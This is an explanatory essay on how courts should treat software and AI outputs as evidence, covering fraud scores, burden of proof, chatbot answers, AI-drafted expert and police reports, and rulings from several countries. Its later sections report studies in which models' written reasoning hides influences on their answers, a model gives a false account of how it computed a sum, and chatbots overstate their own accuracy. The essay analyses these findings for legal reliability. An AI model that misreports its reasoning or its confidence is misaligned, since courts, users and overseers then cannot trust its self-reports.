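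The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). The trial judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Court reversed the murder conviction because jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove his intent.

European human rights law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk containing cannabis at a Paris airport, and French customs law presumed that whoever possessed smuggled goods was responsible for them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the presumption, but held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defense. The presumption in favor of speed cameras is easier to defend under this standard, since the usual penalty is a fine and an independent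 laboratory has tested the device. A fraud conviction based on a secret and untested score would be hard to defend on either ground.

A court can require the accused to raise a doubt without requiring her to prove it. Someone who claims self-defense usually has to point to some evidence of it, and then the prosecution must disprove it. A court could likewise require the woman to give a reason to question her score. She might show that she had recently moved and increased her coverage, which could lead the software to flag an honest claim. That should be enough, because she cannot learn how the software treats such facts until someone discloses it.

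The vendor is not a party to the trial, which complicates the refusal rule. If prosecutors were excused whenever only the vendor objected to disclosure, they could avoid the rule by buying evidence from secretive companies. The vendor's refusal should therefore count against the prosecution, which chose to rely on the score. The judge would exclude the score, and the prosecutors could continue with the neighbor's testimony and any other evidence they had.

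Courts could not simply apply the same consequence to the accused. American jurors may not treat a defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt. English jurors may sometimes draw an inference from it, but they may not convict on silence alone.

Defendants also offer machine evidence, and a strict burden would hurt them. Suppose the woman's electronic door lock recorded a forced entry, but its manufacturer will not explain how the lock detects one. She needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, and a log from an imperfect device can do that. In *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006), the US Supreme Court struck down a state rule that kept out evidence of another person's guilt whenever the prosecution had strong forensic evidence. The Court's reasoning supports a lighter requirement for the defense than for the prosecution, even though the federal evidence rules mostly treat the two sides alike.

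### The fraud score in the civil claim

The presumption of innocence does not apply when the woman sues the insurer. She has to prove the burglary, and an insurer that alleges fraud normally has to prove it. The standard is only "more likely than not", so the insurer could win on the score alone if the court accepts the vendor's figure of 65 percent. At 27 percent, the insurer would need much more evidence.

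If a customer had to disprove an insurer's AI-generated score, the insurer would win with a figure it had never verified, and it would have no reason to choose a vendor that allows outside tests. If the insurer had to prove the score's reliability from the beginning, it would need the vendor's help. It can make cooperation in court a condition of the software contract, which no customer can do.

Requiring her to show a reason for doubt would work reasonably well if her reasons could come from outside the software. For example, the insurer's own inspector may have photographed a broken lock. The photograph conflicts with the program's output, which gives the court good reason to ask how often the program is wrong, even though the photograph does not reveal a fault in it.

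A rule based on disclosure fits this claim best, because the insurer can obtain the information and has chosen to use the score. The court could order it to produce the vendor's test results and the inputs behind the 94, under a confidentiality order. If it refused, the court would presume the score unreliable. That presumption would not establish that the burglary happened, so the policyholder would still have to prove her loss, and the insurer could still call the neighbor. The effect is narrower than under the Product Liability Directive, where a refusal leads the court to presume one of the facts the claimant must prove.

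The burden of proof should depend on who can get information about the system, and that is not always the party offering its output. A policyholder who relies on her door lock's log in a dispute with her insurer is only a customer of the lock's manufacturer and cannot make it explain anything. The court would do better to order the manufacturer to provide the information than to penalize her for not having it.

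### Accurate evidence and crowded courts

A strict burden of proof will sometimes keep out accurate evidence. The fraud software may be as good as its vendor says, and if a court rejects its scores, some dishonest customers will be paid. But this happens only when nobody demonstrates the software's accuracy, and one demonstration can serve in every case that uses the same version. If the software flagged 30 of 3,000 honest claims in a test, the true rate at which it flags honest claims would probably lie between about 0.7 and 1.4 percent, which would rule out 5 percent. At €200 per claim, the test would cost €600,000, or 30 cents per claim when spread over two million claims a year.

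Fraud-detection software is hard to test because it is hard to find claims that are known to be honest or fraudulent. Insurers mostly investigate the claims their software flags, and they may count a customer who gives up as a fraud the software caught. Records collected this way will make the software look better than it is. For a fair test, the vendor would need to pay investigators to examine a random sample of claims, regardless of their scores. It has little reason to do that unless courts insist on seeing the results.

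A small company may not be able to afford such a test, and prosecutors cannot make a foreign vendor run one. In those cases, strict burdens exclude evidence that might have been right. That loss is easier to accept in a criminal trial, where the law already prefers a wrongful acquittal to a wrongful conviction, than in a civil claim, where a mistake harms either side about equally. A civil judge could reasonably admit an untested score and give it little weight.

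Courts can keep hearings about software from taking up too much of judges' time by applying the burden only to contested judgments by machines, not to routine records. Advance notice also helps, because the parties can settle most questions about a system before trial. A court that has already examined a particular version of a system could start from its earlier finding in the next case, unless the opponent has something new.

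Business groups have a fair complaint that the European presumptions rest on vague legal standards. According to Faegre Drinker, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10 for this reason. If nobody knows how much difficulty is "excessive", the parties will argue about that as well as about the product. Evidence rules could reduce the uncertainty by listing what a party must hand over. A party that produced everything on the list would not face the presumption, and one that refused would know the consequence in advance.

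## Language model output as evidence

The insurer that refused the burglary claim at least relied on software built to detect fraud. Suppose instead that an employee pastes the customer's file into ChatGPT and asks whether her claim is genuine, and the insurer offers the reply, a page of reasons for thinking the claim false, in court. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its makers did not build it to judge burglary claims, and probably nobody has tested how well it does so.

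### Why a chatbot differs from a DNA program

A DNA program does one task with one kind of data, so a laboratory can test it on samples from known people and count the mistakes. Users can ask a language model anything, and its error rate on one kind of question reveals little about its error rate on another. For example, a model that passes medical exams may be poor at spotting a false insurance claim.

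The conditions also change from one use to the next. The answer depends on how the user words the question and what else they typed. Companies replace their models every few months, sometimes without changing the product's name. Most chatbots pick among the likely next words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers a minute apart. A speed camera with this much variation would fail the German test for a standardized measurement.

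This variation lets a party rerun the model until it gives a favorable answer. Suppose the model labels the claim fraudulent in 20 percent of runs. An employee who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one output that helps the insurer, so the court needs to see all ten.

Unlike a DNA program, which analyzes a stain, the chatbot works only from the file the employee pasted in, patterns in its training text and sometimes web pages it retrieves. The court can read the file and the web pages itself, but nobody can trace the patterns to their sources. If the file contains the neighbor's statement about the television, jurors who hear her testify and then treat the chatbot's conclusion as further evidence are counting her statement twice.

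Chat logs can be ordinary evidence when they show what a person typed. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They quoted a question he had asked ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. That question is his own statement, and its relevance doesn't depend on ChatGPT's answer.

### Matter of Weber: three answers to one question

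Michael Weber left his son a trust that came to include a house in the Bahamas. Weber's sister managed the trust and sold the house in 2022 for $485,000. The son argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have earned in a Vanguard index fund and cross-checked his calculations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

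In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, which handles estates in New York, the expert witness Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, and he did not know which sources it had used or how it worked. He insisted that specialists in his field generally accept such tools, but he could not name a publication that supported him.

Judge Jonathan Schopf used three court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund from the end of 2004 would be worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large, but he thought any variation cast doubt on the tool's reliability.

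The three answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, which hardly matters in an estimate of damages, but all three were more than $100,000 too high. At the fund's published yearly returns, with dividends reinvested, $250,000 would have grown to about $830,000 over that period. A judge who took the answers' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Its answers included advice to have experts verify its figures, and he concluded that its developers recognize the need for human supervision. They probably do, but a chatbot's answers about itself need checking as much as the rest of its output.

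Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing on whether the relevant field accepts the method. The ruling did not decide the case, because he had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, such as starting the calculation more than three years too early. The disclosure duty is sensible, but the hearing is less suited to the problem. Even if all trust experts accepted Copilot, Ranson's total would still be wrong, and an accountant could have shown that quickly with a spreadsheet.

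### Expert reports that a chatbot wrote

Most American rulings on language models concern expert witnesses who used them. A comment from Lawyers for Civil Justice, in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, lists several. In 2023 a bankruptcy judge excluded an AI-generated report on the collapsed cryptocurrency lender Celsius. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed testimony from an expert who said he had used AI only to confirm conclusions he had already reached. The next month, in music publishers' suit against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, a judge struck a paragraph of an expert's report because AI had garbled a citation.

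When Minnesota defended its law against election deepfakes, its expert on misinformation, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, submitted a declaration that cited nonexistent articles. He had used a chatbot while drafting it. A federal judge excluded the declaration in January 2025.

A slanted report with accurate citations is much harder to recognize than a false citation, which anyone can catch by looking it up. A recent Texas case exposed such a report only because the expert's prompts came out. In 2020 gas leaking from a bad hose exploded at the Watson Grinding plant in Houston, killing three people and destroying about 200 homes. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging that it had not properly serviced the plant's gas detectors. Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that the company's expert asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional" report defending 3M and showing it was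 "0% at fault". The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT produced more than 80 percent of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026).

The plaintiffs' lawyers could test such a report by giving ChatGPT the same documents and asking it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If it returned an equally polished report, the original was about as likely to appear whether or not 3M was to blame. Its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, making it almost worthless as evidence. Human experts slant their reports too, but a prompt usually gives a clearer written record of what the client wanted.

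German courts have dealt with AI-written expert reports through the expert's duties. In November 2025 the Darmstadt Regional Court refused to pay a professor of oral surgery €2,374.50 for a report it believed AI had largely written. According to heise online's *Court cancels fee*, the clues were that almost every sentence was a plain main clause, the expert had addressed the court's order to himself, and a stray half-sentence seemed to come from a prompt. Monotonous prose is weak evidence of machine authorship, since many professors write that way. More seriously, the expert had apparently never examined the plaintiff, and he referred to an accident that had not happened.

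DIHK's *Handreichung an öffentlich bestellte und vereidigte Sachverständige zur Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) notes that that ruling is not final. This guidance, from Germany's chambers of commerce, tells publicly appointed experts to make the professional assessment themselves and to use AI only for minor tasks such as spell checking. An expert who uses AI should disclose the tool, date, prompt, inputs and results, along with his own check of them. Ranson could supply almost none of this. The guidance also recommends assigning the AI a role, which is common advice for getting better answers. The 3M prompt shows why the other side needs to know which role the expert chose.

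An expert can be questioned about a report and held responsible for it. If a party offers a chatbot's answer without an expert, only the company that runs the chatbot can be held responsible. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews, because the court considered the text the operator's own content. The ruling lets a defamed company sue the operator, but questioning the operator would not help a court assess a chatbot's answer as evidence, because the operator knows nothing about the facts behind it.

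### A word shouted in a stadium

Brazilian judges weigh evidence freely, as German judges do, but in April 2026 the country's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) kept an AI-generated report out of a criminal trial. The case appears in Polícia Civil de Santa Catarina's *Informativo da jurisprudência dos Tribunais Superiores* (2026), a digest of rulings for detectives. Prosecutors accused a man of racially insulting someone at a football stadium by calling him a monkey, and a cameraman had filmed the moment. The state's forensic institute analyzed the speech sounds but could not confirm that he had said the word.

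The police then had an investigator run the video through Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search tool. The report concluded that the man had used the word, and the indictment relied on it. The defense complained to the STJ (2025) that the institute had twice ruled out the expression and that prosecutors had treated the AI report as official.

The court held that the report lacked the minimum reliability that any evidence needs, though it did not find the report unlawful. It criticized the police for confirmation bias because they had sought another answer after the official one disappointed them. A Brazilian judge may reject an expert's findings only for sound technical or scientific reasons, and a chatbot's output did not provide them.

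Some of the court's technical reasoning is wrong. It thought that language models process only text, but Gemini accepts audio directly. It also thought that these tools do not consult current sources, but Perplexity is built to do so. A later court that notices these mistakes might conclude that the objection no longer applies. The better reason for the result is that nobody had tested either tool on words shouted in a noisy stadium.

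Two days later the justice who wrote that opinion signed STJ's *Recurso em Habeas Corpus Nº 235625* (2026), about ordinary video files in the case of someone accused of breaching a protective order. It repeats four requirements for digital evidence from the court's earlier rulings. The parties must be able to audit the method, the same steps must always give the same result, a different method should give that result too, and good technical practice must support the method. Evidence that fails any of these has little or no value, and the state has to prove that its digital evidence is intact. A chatbot's answer does badly on all four. Schopf got three different figures from the same question, and in the stadium case the institute's method and the chatbots' led to opposite conclusions.

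In October 2025 the STJ (2025) had used similar language about a letter that a medium claimed to have written on behalf of a dead person. The court excluded it from a jury case because no solid scientific evidence supports such letters. The comparison is imperfect, since language models are often right. But Brazilian jurors, like American ones, give no reasons for their verdicts, so nobody could have found out later whether the letter had persuaded them.

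### Police reports

A police report drafted by AI is a less obvious case because an officer signs it. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, wrote an opinion about immigration agents' use of force against protesters. She noted that one agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and used its output as the narrative in his report. Ellis thought this further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the body-camera footage.

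An officer can check an AI-drafted report against footage of the incident. If there is no footage, the report may be the only record made near the time, and the officer will reread it before testifying months later. By then she may not be able to tell what she remembers from what the software supplied. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, documented that Draft One, a widely used program that drafts reports from body-camera audio, was designed not to keep its original drafts. California has since required police to disclose that AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final one. A defense lawyer can then compare the two to see which sentences the officer changed and which she accepted.

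### Reasons on request

Lawyers for Civil Justice lists questions that a cross-examiner can ask a human expert, such as why the expert chose this conclusion over the alternatives and how certain the expert is. Its comment to the Committee argues that nobody can ask a machine any of these questions. That is true of a drowsiness detector, but a language model will answer all of them fluently. It is difficult to find out whether those answers describe how the model produced its output.

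In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more complete explanation.

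The research group METR got more favorable results later in 2025, when it ran similar tests with clues that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning almost always revealed the clue. Reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer is therefore more informative than reasoning that accompanies an answer it could have produced anyway. For many courtroom questions, such as whether a claim looks suspicious, the reasoning is probably closer to the second kind.

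Explanations that a user requests after a model has answered deserve the least trust. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which it had not used.

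In the burglary claim, the chatbot's page of reasons cannot serve as the output explanation the customer needs. If asking a chatbot to explain itself satisfied a legal duty to explain, parties could meet that duty without revealing why the chatbot gave its answer. An expert could instead test the effect of one fact in the file, such as the customer's recent increase in coverage, by running the question 50 times with it and 50 times without it. If the share of answers labeling the claim fraudulent fell from 80 to 20 percent when the fact was removed, the increase strongly influenced the answer, even if the original page never mentioned it. The expert can run this test only if the insurer kept the full prompt and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

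Fluent reasons can also make poorly supported findings harder to catch on appeal in systems that rely on written judgments. Appeal courts check these judgments for gaps and contradictions. A judge who accepts a drowsiness alert can write little about why it was right, so the appeal court can see the gap. If the judge instead accepts the chatbot's page and copies its four coherent reasons into the judgment, the appeal court would probably find neither.

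Jurors may trust language models' answers too much. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people shown language models' answers with their usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

### Confidence and consistency

A lawyer might ask the chatbot how sure it is. A stated confidence of 90 percent is useful only if answers given with that confidence are right nine times in ten, a property called calibration. If they are right only six times in ten, the odds that such an answer is correct are 1.5 to 1, not 9 to 1.

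In 2025, Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and several chatbots to predict their scores on various tasks and then to estimate afterwards how they had done. People tended to lower their estimates after doing badly, but some of the chatbots did not. When asked to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

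Part of the cause may be how developers test models. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that training favors guessing because most tests give credit for correct answers and none for admitting ignorance. They compared two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older model answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer model answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older model would rank higher on accuracy alone, but a court should care about the share of errors among the answers given, which was about 76 percent for the older model and 54 percent for the newer one.

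A language model's answer to a legal question can change when the question is repeated or rephrased. In 2025 Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme drew 500 questions from real court cases, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking who should win. They put each question to several leading models repeatedly, with the randomness setting at zero. Even so, the most consistent model gave conflicting answers to about one question in ten, and the least consistent to about half. The same year, the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms depended heavily on how the question was phrased and which model answered it.

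Companies have since replaced the models in all of these studies, and newer ones do better on many tests. That does not help the insurer much, because a better average on other questions does not establish the error rate for burglary claims. Perfect consistency would not settle the matter either, as the three Copilot answers showed.

### Outputs that someone can check

These doubts matter less when somebody can confirm the answer without trusting the model.

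| Output | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An email found among two million | Open it and read it | Whether the search missed others |
| A calculation | Repeat it from the same inputs | Whether the inputs were right |
| A computer-checked proof | Run the proof checker again | Whether the formal statement describes the real device |
| A translation | Ask a second translator | Passages that translators read differently |
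| An opinion on who was at fault | Investigate the facts afresh | Everything the new investigation does not settle |

If a language model helps a party find an email or prepare a spreadsheet, the party can offer that document as evidence without showing that the model is reliable, just as it would not have to explain which colleague suggested where to look. For a calculation, it makes sense to ask the model for a formula or program as well as the total, so that an opponent can inspect the method.

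However, checking means reading the source, not just confirming that it exists. Stanford researchers put more than 200 legal questions to AI research tools sold to lawyers, and reported in 2025 that the tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. It is also much easier to prove by searching that a document exists than that it does not. If a prosecutor's model finds nothing helpful to the defense in two million emails, someone would have to read a random sample by hand to estimate how much the model had missed.

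A computer-checked proof gives the strongest assurance. A small program verifies that every step follows from the stated assumptions, so it does not matter whether a mathematician or a language model found the proof. Suppose a car maker offers a proof that its software can never release the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal. A court can accept the logic and still ask whether the proof covers the software version in this car, and whether a faulty sensor could report that the driver had lifted his foot.

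### Evidence or only a lead

Courts should normally treat the insurer's page, and any other answer they could accept only by trusting the model, as a lead. A lead can suggest where to look but cannot count toward proof. Anything useful in the page can reach the court in another form. If the page lists a door lock that the customer described but the building does not have, the insurer can prove the discrepancy with a photograph. If it contains an argument that the timing of the claim is suspicious, the insurer's lawyer can make the same argument, and the judge can assess it without giving it extra weight for coming from a computer.

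Advocates of free proof can object that excluding a language model's answer throws information away. A judge could hear the answer and give it little weight, and people who cannot afford an expert may have nothing better. Some judges have already consulted chatbots themselves. In a 2024 dispute between neighbors, a Dutch judge used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last and what electricity costs. In 2025 a dissenting judge on the highest court of the District of Columbia asked it whether leaving a dog in a car on a 98-degree day would harm the animal, to show what people commonly know. The majority found the evidence insufficient and overturned the owner's conviction.

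These were modest uses, and the answers were plausible. But published statistics record what electricity costs, and researchers have measured how fast parked cars heat up. If a judge cites these sources, the losing side can check them for mistakes. German courts do not require proof of generally known facts, and judges may look these up in reliable public sources. They should not treat a chatbot as such a source, because the next user may get a different answer.

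The stronger objection is that a model may be more accurate than the human expert a party could afford. The party can show this by fixing the model's version, the wording of the prompt and the number of runs, which turns the general-purpose model into a system with one task, and then testing that system on similar cases whose answers are known. Draft Rule 707 would require roughly the same. In the stadium case, testers could have recorded actors shouting the insult and similar-sounding words over crowd noise. If the tool reported the insult in 90 percent of the recordings that contained it and 30 percent of those that did not, its likelihood ratio would be 3, which is some evidence but not enough to outweigh a careful phonetic analysis. Even if the tool did better, the chance of an undetected failure would limit the weight of its result, as it does with DNA software.

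A chatbot's answer is weak evidence by itself, even for a criminal defendant, who need only raise a reasonable doubt. But it can help a defense lawyer who has no expert find a question to ask the prosecution's expert. A judge should not refuse a request for a second analysis merely because the lawyer got the idea from a chatbot.

Even when police use a chatbot's output only as a lead, it can contaminate later evidence. If detectives tell a spectator that a chatbot reported an insult, and the spectator then remembers hearing it, the spectator's account is not independent evidence. Police should therefore save the prompt and every answer, and interview witnesses before telling them what the chatbot returned.
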